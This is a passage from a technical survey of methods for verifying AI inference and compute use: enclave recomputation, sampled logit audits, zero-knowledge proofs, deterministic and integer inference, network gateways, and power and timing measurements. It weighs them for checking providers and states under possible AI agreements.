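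Enclaves on CPUs are more widely available than those on GPUs, but they are slow and often small. Jin and colleagues had 16 GB of enclave memory, which the 16-bit weights of an 8-billion-parameter model would fill on their own. Their system, AFTUNE, therefore lets the provider serve requests on ordinary GPUs and later recomputes a few layers in the enclave. With Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, and blocks of four layers, the basic procedure is:

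1. The provider saves the values that pass from each block to the next and sends the customer their hashes.
2. The customer then picks a block to check.
3. The enclave loads that block's weights, input and output, and compares them with the hashes.
4. The enclave recomputes the output from the input and checks that the result is close to the saved one.

Blocks can be checked separately because each block's output is the next block's input, so a single hash covers both. This chain starts from the customer's own input and a hash of the weights that the provider published in advance. If the provider replaces the weights in one block, a single random check has a one-in-eight chance of finding the mismatch. A check of any block should fail if the whole model is different. The start of the chain is the weak point, because a customer cannot hash a system prompt it has never seen.

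With blocks of four layers, recording raised the time for a Llama-3.1-8B request from 341 to 355 milliseconds, and verification took 12.5 seconds. For Qwen3-14B, recording raised the time from 339 to 363 milliseconds, and verification took 27 seconds.

The more serious drawback is that the test is less secure at low numerical precision. The enclave's CPU rounds differently from the GPU, so the test has to allow small differences. Jin and colleagues looked for the smallest change to the saved values that would alter the model's prediction. In BF16, such changes were often no larger than the rounding differences, so a provider could manipulate an answer without failing the test. They note that finding the right change takes longer than a customer would normally wait for an answer, but they don't consider this a guarantee against manipulation. In FP32, the rounding differences were three to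 four orders of magnitude smaller, and Jin and colleagues recommend it as the minimum precision. Most providers serve their models in 16 bits or fewer, so using AFTUNE as recommended would make their services much slower.

Jin and colleagues chose AFTUNE's tolerance to allow for differences in hardware and software. It should therefore detect a provider that secretly stores its weights in 4 bits, but it would accept a new kernel or four extra requests in a batch of sixteen.

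An exact test inside the enclave could perhaps detect those too. Cankaya's emulator runs on a CPU and predicts the exact bits of a GPU's output, so the enclave could use it to recompute a block at the declared batch size and require a perfect match. Using AFTUNE's blocks would keep memory use low, and the weights would stay secret. Neither Cankaya nor Jin and colleagues have built this, and it would need an emulator that handles batched decode.

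### Auditing a sample of answers

*IMMACULATE* starts from the observation that a provider saves little money unless it cheats often. The provider publishes a hash of its full-precision model. With each answer, it also sends a commitment to the logits its service computed, which takes up about 1 KB per token even for the largest open models. The auditor poses as an ordinary customer and asks for proof only after receiving the answer and the commitment.

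The provider must then prove how far the committed logits are from those of the full-precision model on the same tokens. One measure is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. If one model gives two tokens probabilities of 60% and 40% and the other gives them 55% and 45%, the distance is 0.05. For LLaMA3-70B, the distance exceeded 0.1 at 0.017% of positions in honest BF16 runs, at 1.7% with FP8 arithmetic, and at 11% when the 8B model replaced it.

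A single answer is weak evidence. With thresholds meant to keep false alarms below one in 100,000, the test flagged between 1.3% and 10.3% of FP8 answers, and between 42% and 99% of answers from a smaller model. The experiments used only 1,500 prompts, so the false-alarm rate is extrapolated from a curve fitted to the tail of the distribution.

Suppose a provider uses FP8 for a tenth of its requests and the test flags 1% of those. An auditor who checks 3,000 requests a day can then expect three flags a day. *IMMACULATE* proposes allowing three flags a day to protect honest providers, so this provider would exceed the limit on about a third of days. It would have about a 1% chance of staying within the limit for ten days in a row.

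The *IMMACULATE* prototype recomputes each audited answer in an enclave on an Intel CPU instead of producing a cryptographic proof, so the auditor has to trust Intel. The paper presents the method as independent of trusted hardware, and a cryptographic proof could in principle make it so. Recomputing an answer in the enclave takes 400 to 900 times as long as generating it on GPUs. Ordinary serving loses at most 1% of its throughput.

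The method treats BF16 numerical noise as harmless, so changes to the kernel or batch size that stay within that noise would go undetected. It also assumes a provider that only wants to save or make money, and excludes cheating that increases computation. This threat model does not cover a provider that adds hidden requests to its batches.

### Proving that each step stayed within its rounding limits

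A zero-knowledge proof is a file that convinces a verifier that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data. Earlier proof systems for language models prove a version of the model rewritten in integer arithmetic. As Song points out, the GPU doesn't run that version, so an honest provider may find that the answer it sent differs from the one it can prove. FlashProve-Next, which Song released in November 2026, proves statements about the ordinary floating-point run instead:

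1. The provider publishes a commitment that fixes the deployed weights, number formats, hidden prompts, sampling rule and rounding limits without revealing them.
2. The engine answers as usual while recording the inputs and outputs of its matrix multiplications and attention steps. The provider then commits to this record.
3. A random draw selects parts of the computation, with expensive parts more likely to come up, and some of the generated tokens.
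4. The proof shows that each selected output is within its rounding limit of the exact result for the recorded input, and that the sampling rule allows each selected token.

Every check starts from recorded inputs, so rounding errors don't build up from layer to layer. The limit depends on how many additions are done in sequence and how large the terms are. In the three-digit example, numbers between 1,000 and 10,000 are 10 apart, so each addition is off by at most 5 and two additions by at most 10. The exact value of 1230 + 4 + 4 is 1238, so both 1230 and 1240 are within the limit of 10. A proof with this limit therefore can't show which order the GPU used.

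A provider that never added the 4s could also report 1230 and stay within the limit. Song measured how much computation a provider could skip by ignoring cached tokens that receive very little attention. With Qwen3-4B and a text of 32,768 tokens, it was 52–55%. Recording one more number per attention head and token reduced this to 33–37%. These are upper bounds, because the simulated provider knew in advance which tokens it could ignore.

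### The threshold of one half

By default, the guarantee applies only if at least half of the computation, measured by compute used, is outside its limits, or if at least half of the generated tokens break the sampling rule. Song counts computation for input tokens and generated tokens separately.

If half of the pieces in a group are bad, *k* random draws all miss them with probability 2^−*k*. The provider can generate the draws itself by hashing its commitment, but it can then retry with a new random value whenever it dislikes the result. Song allows for 2^64 attempts over the lifetime of the service and limits the total chance that any of them succeeds to 2^−40. This takes 64 + 40 = 104 draws, plus one to leave room for other sources of error. Using 105 draws for each of the two kinds of computation and 105 for the tokens gives a total of 315. Lowering the threshold from one half bad pieces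 to one tenth would raise the total to 2,073 draws and require about 6.6 times as much proving.

Song warns that a provider could skip just under half of the work in every answer and still be accepted. This somewhat overstates the danger, because the proof fails if even one of the pieces drawn is bad. If a tenth of one group is bad, 105 draws miss every bad piece about once in 64,000 attempts. But a determined provider can make that many attempts, since each takes little more than computing a new hash.

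FlashProve-Next also has a mode in which the verifier supplies the random seed after receiving the commitment, so the provider gets only one attempt. This mode uses 51 draws per group, and the same provider would escape detection about once in 200 answers.

### How long the proofs take

| Model and version | Draws | Time to answer | Time to prove | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, first version | 315 | 3.8 seconds | 65 minutes | 12 seconds |
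| Qwen3-0.6B, newer version | 153 | 5.5 seconds | 9.5 minutes | 11 seconds |
| Qwen3-4B, newer version | 6 | Not given | 4.6 minutes | 7 seconds |

The two versions ran on different GPUs, so only part of the improvement comes from the software. Song has not yet completed the argument that the newer version keeps everything secret. The six draws for Qwen3-4B were a development test and give almost no security. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, Song proved only individual matrix multiplications, with public weights and no link to the answer the customer received. A complete proof for a model the size of the leading closed ones is therefore some way off.

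Proving an answer takes about 100 times as long as generating it, so Song suggests proving at most 1% of answers, selected at random after the provider has committed to all of them. Proving 1% would still roughly double the computation needed to run the service.

### What a valid proof leaves open

In Song's tests with Qwen3-0.6B, every matrix multiplication that used 4-bit or simulated 8-bit weights exceeded its limits. The commitment also covers the hidden prompt, which AFTUNE cannot check. The proof shows that the provider used the model it had committed to, but not that this is the model it advertised.

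Song says the proof is about "possession of a compliant trace, not about which GPU executed what". It would still be valid if the provider had computed the answer on an undeclared chip in another country. The rounding limits are designed to allow any batch size, kernel shape or number of GPUs. If a proof could fail because of other requests in the batch, the failure would reveal something about other customers.

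Some software changes do push results outside the limits. By default, PyTorch lets cuBLAS store the partial sums of long additions in 16 bits. Song's limits assume 32 bits, and with the default setting some prefill results exceeded them by a factor of up to 39. The check could therefore catch a provider that switched to this setting without declaring it, but it could also flag an honest provider that forgot to switch it off.

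### Pinning the stack

To allow exact comparisons, EigenAI has each request specify the container (a fixed package of software), GPU type, driver version and seed to use. The operator signs a receipt containing hashes of the request and the output. The matrix kernels add numbers in a fixed order and run at 95% to 98% of the speed of cuBLAS. Outputs still varied at first because of faulty memory, so the developers had to require error-correcting memory.

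EigenAI keeps prompts private by encrypting them along with the outputs and splitting the decryption key among several servers. If someone disputes an answer, a committee of verifiers starts enclaves with the approved software. The servers release their parts of the key only to enclaves that pass attestation. Each enclave decrypts the request, reruns it and votes, and the operator loses a deposit if fewer than two thirds of the committee confirm its output. A provider with secret weights would have to send the weights to the verifiers' enclaves too, so a leak would do much more harm.

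The deposit gives a simple condition for deterring a covert adversary. If cheating gains *G*, the deposit is *S* and the chance of a successful challenge is π, cheating loses money on average when

π > *G* / (*G* + *S*).

If a provider would gain $1,000 by cheating undetected and lose a $99,000 deposit if caught, a detection probability just over 1% is enough to deter it. This works for a provider that cares only about money, but a state may have other aims.

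As with other exact tests, a mismatch in EigenAI is evidence that the stack changed, but a match doesn't rule out every change. EigenAI's outputs stayed the same when the number of GPUs changed. It also uses batch-invariant kernels, so the four extra requests wouldn't change the outputs either.

### The same bits on any machine

In *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic*, Karim (2026) avoids floating-point numbers while the model runs. His program, tritify, stores weights and intermediate values as integers with a scale factor. Integer addition gives the same result in any order, so 1230 + 4 + 4 is always 1238. Scaling and rounding also use integer operations and follow one fixed rule on all machines, so that step can't produce different results in different kernels, as it did in Chen's two 8-bit kernels.

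An Apple laptop and an AMD server produced logits with the same hash when running Qwen2.5-0.5B with 512 tokens. Karim also split GLM-4.5-Air, a 107-billion-parameter model, among three machines, and the results matched those of a single machine at all 46 layers. Generating a seven-token answer took more than ten minutes. He has shown matching bits on a GPU only for a single matrix multiplication.

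The integer model also differs slightly from the original floating-point model. In the 512-token test, the two models had the same most likely next token at 509 positions.

A match now provides no evidence about the stack, because an honest run on any chip or kernel gives the same bits. This helps customers, because any computer can do the replay and every mismatch is meaningful. But an inspector who wants to know which chips ran the model loses the evidence that rounding differences used to provide.

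The outputs can still contain some evidence about the batch. Tritify sets the scale of each group of intermediate values from the largest value in it, so a different batch can change the scale and therefore the rounding. Karim observed such a difference between prefill and step-by-step decode. The four extra requests could slightly change all sixteen declared answers if they contained a larger value than the declared requests did, but otherwise they would leave no trace in the outputs. The verifier would need the contents of the whole batch to replay it. A version of the program that set a separate scale for each request would remove the effect.

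Karim stresses that computing in exact integers does not by itself keep anything secret, and he has not yet designed a protocol for dealing with a dishonest provider. But it could simplify the other methods. An enclave on any CPU could check a GPU's work exactly, so AFTUNE would no longer need a tolerance. If the service itself ran in integers, a proof about an integer model would describe the model that actually produced the answer.

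The table compares the methods. The costs come from different models and hardware, so they show only rough orders of magnitude.

| Method | What the verifier must see | Whom it must trust | Cost | Changes it detects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole service in GPU enclaves | A signed measurement | The chip maker, and whoever reviewed the software | About 3% to 20% of throughput | Any change to the measured software; batch size only if the attested engine reports it |
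| AFTUNE | Hashes and the enclave's verdict | The CPU maker | 4% to 15% more time per request for language models, and FP32 arithmetic | Wrong weights or altered values; not the stack or batch size |
| *IMMACULATE* (prototype) | Commitments and logit distances | The CPU maker | Up to 1% of throughput; 400 to 900 times the inference time per audit | A wrong model or FP8; not ordinary changes of kernel or batch size |
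| FlashProve-Next | A public commitment, the answer and a proof | No person or company, but the cryptography must hold | About 100 times the inference time per proof, for a very small model | A wrong model, number format or hidden prompt; software only if it exceeds the rounding limits; not batch size |
| EigenAI | A receipt and the committee's verdict | The enclave makers and two thirds of the verifiers, weighted by deposit | 2% to 5% slower matrix kernels, plus a full replay per dispute | A wrong model, another GPU generation, or software that changes the bits; not batch size |
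| Exact integer inference | The weights and the whole input, unless an enclave or proof hides them | Nobody, if the verifier reruns everything | Slower than ordinary inference, plus a full replay | A wrong model or input; not the stack; batch size only sometimes |

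## Work outside the declared record

If a verifier reruns a random sample of a provider's declared requests and every bit of the outputs matches, it has good evidence that the declared work ran as stated. It still doesn't know whether the provider's chips did anything else. An extra request inside a declared batch can change the rounding in the other requests' outputs, but a job on another server has no effect on the declared outputs, so recomputing them can't reveal it.

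This gap matters little to most customers, but an inspector who has to confirm that a state is not developing AI in secret can't ignore it.

### Correct declarations and complete ones

Nuclear inspectors have the same problem. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks whether a state's declarations are correct and, separately, whether they are complete. Baker and colleagues started from this distinction and divided the verification of AI agreements into four tasks.

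| What the verifier has to confirm | Example of a violation | Does recomputation test it? |
|---|---|---|
| Declared work ran as stated | The provider declares 16-bit weights but uses 4-bit ones | Yes |
| Declared work follows the rules | The declared model never passed a required safety test | Only in part, by confirming which model the provider ran |
| Known data centers did no other large-scale work | Some of the chips train an undeclared model | No |
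| No undeclared data centers exist | A state owns a large cluster that it never reported | No |

The necessary tasks depend on the rule. If a company only has to run the model it claims to run, the first task is enough. If the rule caps how many chips a state may own, the last task is enough, because it doesn't matter what the chips do. A ban on a certain kind of model requires nearly all the tasks. Baker and colleagues point out that a verification system is about as strong as its weakest part, since a party that wants to break the rules will do so where it is least likely to be caught. If replay exposes 96% of false declarations but inspectors would find a secret data center only 20% of the time, raising the 96% to 99% would hardly help.

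Their proposals cover the use of thousands of chips for several months. Four unlogged requests on one server are far below that scale, but unlogged requests across a whole fleet might not be.

Recomputation doesn't fully accomplish the first task either. Rerunning a program shows that it produces the declared result, but not that the provider ran it or that the work took as much computation as the provider stated. Overstating the computation would make chips look busier than they were. Baker and colleagues list further checks, such as requiring the model's intermediate values to match, but they don't know which combination of checks would rule out every fabricated record.

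### Recomputation in the proposals

Three reports set out most of the current thinking on how states could verify AI agreements, and all three combine a check on declared work with other evidence.

The earliest is by Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). One of their goals is to confirm that known data centers are not carrying out a large training run. Each data center would keep a registry of what its chips did, and the verifier would rerun part of the registered work in a data center that both sides trust. The operator would then show that too few chip-hours remain for such a run. Scher and Thiergart call the trusted data center "a tall order", and expect most of the methods in their report to need years of research. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the report keeps the same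 basic plan.

They are more optimistic about limiting what the chips can do. Chips in a large training run constantly exchange data with one another, while a chat service sends and receives only text. The chips could be divided into groups of 128, with fast connections inside each group and a very slow connection to everything else. Each group could still answer requests but would be of little use in a training run spread over many groups. The verifier would need physical access to confirm the limit but would not have to see any code.

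*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), by Harack and colleagues at the University of Oxford, proposes simple verification hardware in ordinary data centers and a jointly verified data center for private computation. It concludes that, under deliberately pessimistic assumptions, states could verify compliance with rules on AI in data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort.

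Baker and colleagues give the most detail on recomputation. They consider exactly repeatable inference feasible and assign it to the first task in the table. To look for undeclared work, they would add devices that record network traffic or sensors that measure properties such as power use. They expect that people could still circumvent these technical methods until research advances substantially. Whistleblower programs, staff interviews and intelligence work could begin sooner and apply to all four tasks, including the search for secret data centers. Their effectiveness would depend on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

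All of this concerns agreements that states might make. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) mentions existing laws in China, the European Union and California that cover acceptable uses, transparency or testing, but it doesn't name any law or treaty in force that requires a provider to let someone recompute its outputs.

### Fixing the record before the check

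Baker and colleagues suggest that a provider could give the verifier hashes of its records in advance. The verifier could then select from the hashes without seeing the data, and the provider would need to keep only the selected records. But if the provider computes the hashes itself, it can leave a request out of its log, and that request will have no hash for the verifier to select.

Cankaya and colleagues would therefore take the hashes from the network cables. They propose a gateway device on every connection between a data center and the outside world, which would work as follows:

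1. A customer's request arrives, and the data center removes the encryption that protected it on the internet.
2. The gateway overwrites the parts of the network headers that a sender can choose freely, and releases packets on a fixed schedule. This leaves little room for messages in the headers or the timing.
3. It hashes the contents of the packets in groups and sends only the hashes to the verifier. Answers leaving the data center go through the same process.
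4. The provider stores the full data.
5. The verifier later picks a hash, and the provider has to send the matching prompts and answers to a protected facility. The facility recomputes the answers, rebuilds the packets and checks that they give the same hash.

Suppose each group has 150 packets and each packet carries one output token. One prompt produces 120 tokens and the next produces 70. The first hash covers the first answer and 30 tokens of the second, and the second answer's remaining 40 tokens go into the next hash. If the provider logged only the first prompt, it could not reproduce either hash. The record is therefore complete for everything that passed through the gateway.

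Very large groups require the facility to recompute a great deal for each check, but very small ones would let the verifier discover what customers received by hashing likely phrases until one matched. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a single specialized chip could do this within a month for phrases of up to about seven tokens, so they recommend hashing at least ten tokens together.

Keeping the data is cheap. A data center with 100,000 GPUs that each produce 2,000 tokens per second would store about 1,260 petabytes a year, mostly because the usual streaming format wraps each token in about 200 bytes of text. The hard drives would cost around €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of the data center. Better formatting and compression could reduce the amount of data by orders of magnitude.

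### Whom the two sides have to trust

The design doesn't require a processor that both sides trust, which is an advantage because proving that a chip has no hidden functions is very hard. Each side relies on its own devices and watches the other's through optical splitters, passive parts that send a copy of the light in a fiber down a second path. The provider gets a copy of everything sent to the verifier, so it can confirm that only hashes leave. For the random header values, each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the gateway combines the two, so neither side can choose the result.

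Nobody has built the gateway yet. Cankaya and colleagues, who think a small team could build a demonstration in a few months, simulated it at about 39 megabits per second, though other groups have built devices that clean up traffic in a similar way at 100 gigabits per second. The recomputation facility is a separate project, as is the physical monitoring needed to make sure no data leaves by another route.

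The hashes also don't reveal work whose results stay inside the data center. Cankaya and colleagues write that the gateway does not directly prevent undeclared work, only the removal of its results. In an appendix, they argue that enough successful checks would show that the provider had no time or spare chips for anything else. That would follow only if the verifier also knew the data center's total computing capacity, which network traffic doesn't reveal. The gateway is also less useful when a valuable result is small.

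The main remaining leak is in the answers themselves. If the facility accepts small differences between the original and recomputed outputs, a provider has some freedom in its choice of tokens. Cankaya and colleagues put the resulting leak at about 0.1 bits per token. For 200,000 GPUs producing 2,000 tokens per second each, that is 40 megabits per second in the worst case, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Exact replay could bring the leak close to zero.

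Devices on the connections inside the data center could provide evidence about the work itself. Baker and colleagues estimate that the data from one such device would fill a one-terabyte drive every 0.1 to 10 seconds, so the verifier could keep only samples. There is no established way to tell from those samples whether the chips ran only the declared program. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper published by MIRI, nevertheless makes network devices and recomputation the core of a system that states could add to existing data centers.

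### Counting chip-hours

The verifier could also check whether the declared work accounts for the time the chips were running. Baker and colleagues call this compute accounting. In the simplest version, the verifier divides the number of declared operations by the number an efficient system would complete in one chip-hour.

A data center with 1,000 chips has 24,000 chip-hours a day. If the declared requests would take an efficient system 18,000 chip-hours, the provider may have used the other 6,000 for undeclared work, but it may also have received few requests overnight or kept its batches small to answer customers faster. Baker and colleagues note that the share of a chip's peak speed that a program uses can range from below 1% to around 90%.

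Recomputation is necessary here because the verifier can count declared operations only if they took place. It can't show what the chips did in the remaining hours, so the verifier also needs some measurement of the chips.

### What a power meter can exclude

Every operation uses energy, and a provider can't easily falsify a meter on the power cable. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates how much undeclared work such a meter could miss. It expresses this as β, the largest amount of hidden computation that the power readings can't exclude, divided by the amount the machine could do in the same time at full speed in the declared number format. If β is 0.5, the hidden work could be as much as half of that full-speed amount.

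A meter measures only total energy. The energy per operation depends on the number format, the values being multiplied, where the data is stored and the chip's voltage. The same reading can therefore come from a little expensive work or a lot of cheap work. Kimpson and colleagues combine this uncertainty with the limit on how much work fits on the chip:

β = the smaller of *h* × (*r*₁ − *r*₀) / *c* + *b* and (1 − *h*) × γ.

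Here *h* is the share of the machine's capacity that the declared work uses, and *r*₁ and *r*₀ are the highest and lowest energy that a declared operation might use. The lowest energy for a hidden operation is *c*. The term *b* allows for uncertainty about the power the chip uses apart from computing, and γ is how much faster the hidden work could run in another number format.

On an A100 running 16-bit work, a declared operation cost between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), and the cheapest hidden operation cost 0.51. The uncertainty about other power use was 41.2 watts, which makes *b* about 0.26. An A100 can process 8-bit integers at twice its 16-bit rate, so γ is 2. The worst case occurs when the declared work uses 42% of the machine:

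- energy: 0.42 × 1.09 / 0.51 + 0.26 = 1.16
- remaining capacity: 0.58 × 2 = 1.16.

β is above 1 because the hidden work could use the faster format. This is a cautious upper limit, since it assumes that every uncertain quantity takes its least favorable value at once. In pairs of runs that used equal energy, Kimpson and colleagues showed that the difference in work could reach at least 0.41 of the machine's capacity. The true worst case for this chip is therefore somewhere between 0.41 and 1.16.

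The figure falls as the verifier learns or assumes more. Each row of the table keeps the conditions of the rows above it.

| Added condition | β |
|---|---|
| The verifier has the energy reading and has confirmed the declared number format | 1.16 |
| It reruns the declared work on similar hardware, at the clock speed that the provider used | 0.34 |
| Hidden operations cost at least as much energy as those in two test versions of a transformer layer | 0.071 |
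| The chip was in use throughout, so its other power use can't have been that of a cold chip | 0.059 |

Rerunning the work helps because the verifier then has the actual inputs and can measure how much energy it takes to process them. This reduces the uncertainty about the energy of each declared operation from 1.09 picojoules to an assumed 0.05. About three quarters of the remaining 0.34 comes from uncertainty about the chip's other power use. Measuring the energy requires a real GPU. Cankaya's emulator could confirm the outputs on an ordinary processor, but it would not show how much energy a GPU should have used.

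β can't yet be reduced to 0.34. Voltage changes with clock speed, and Kimpson and colleagues say that no method of reading or fixing the provider's clock is ready for use. Without one, β stays at about 1 even if the verifier reruns everything. The 0.05 is also an assumption, though measurements on three more A100s agreed to within 2–3%, which supports it for chips of the same model. With a gap of 0.2 picojoules, which they use to represent hardware from another manufacturer, β would be about 0.54.

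The two lowest figures depend on what the hidden work is. The 0.51 picojoules per operation came from multiplying zeros, which accomplishes nothing. A transformer layer processing real text used at least 2.53 picojoules per operation, so the same unexplained energy would be enough for about a fifth as many operations. But Kimpson and colleagues tested only two versions of one layer and don't claim that all useful work takes this much energy.

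All the measurements were made on A100s at one site, using the chips' built-in energy counters. A real verifier would use an external meter, which would also count the energy used for cooling and lost in the power supply. It is still an open question how to extend the calculation to a building full of GPUs.

Four extra requests in a batch of sixteen might go undetected even under the tightest conditions. They increase the number of operations by a quarter. According to the formula, this stays within the limit if the declared sixteen use less than about 17% of the chip's capacity, as decode with small batches often does.

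### Timing and memory

A verifier can also give a chip a task and time its answer. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) tested several such tasks on NVIDIA T4 and H100 chips, including searching for a hash with certain properties and multiplying large matrices. The answers took longer when a language model was running on the same chip, and larger models generally caused longer delays. Sending tasks continuously used a lot of power and slowed the chip's ordinary work.

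The memory test by Monfared and colleagues interferes much less. The verifier fills 60 GB of an H100's memory with random data and, at unpredictable times, asks for a hash that depends on that data and on a new random number. The answer takes over 350 milliseconds longer if the GPU has to fetch the data from the server's main memory instead of its own. When they loaded a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters, part of the random data no longer fit in the GPU's memory, and the delay was easy to see.

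These tests are most useful for chips that the provider declares idle. On a chip that is serving customers, declared and undeclared work can cause the same delay, and the declared model needs the memory that the test would fill. Even on an idle 80 GB H100, 60 GB of test data leaves about 20 GB free, enough for the 16-bit weights of Qwen3-8B. The memory test can therefore show that a very large model isn't loaded, but not that the chip is idle. The MIRI working paper includes "memory pinging" as an optional addition to its network devices.

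Monfared and colleagues suggest mixing into the task a calculation whose last digits depend on how the GPU model rounds, so that a different type of chip could not easily do the task in place of the expected one. Another chip of the same model still could. They have not yet set thresholds for any of the tests or measured how often the tests would give a wrong result.
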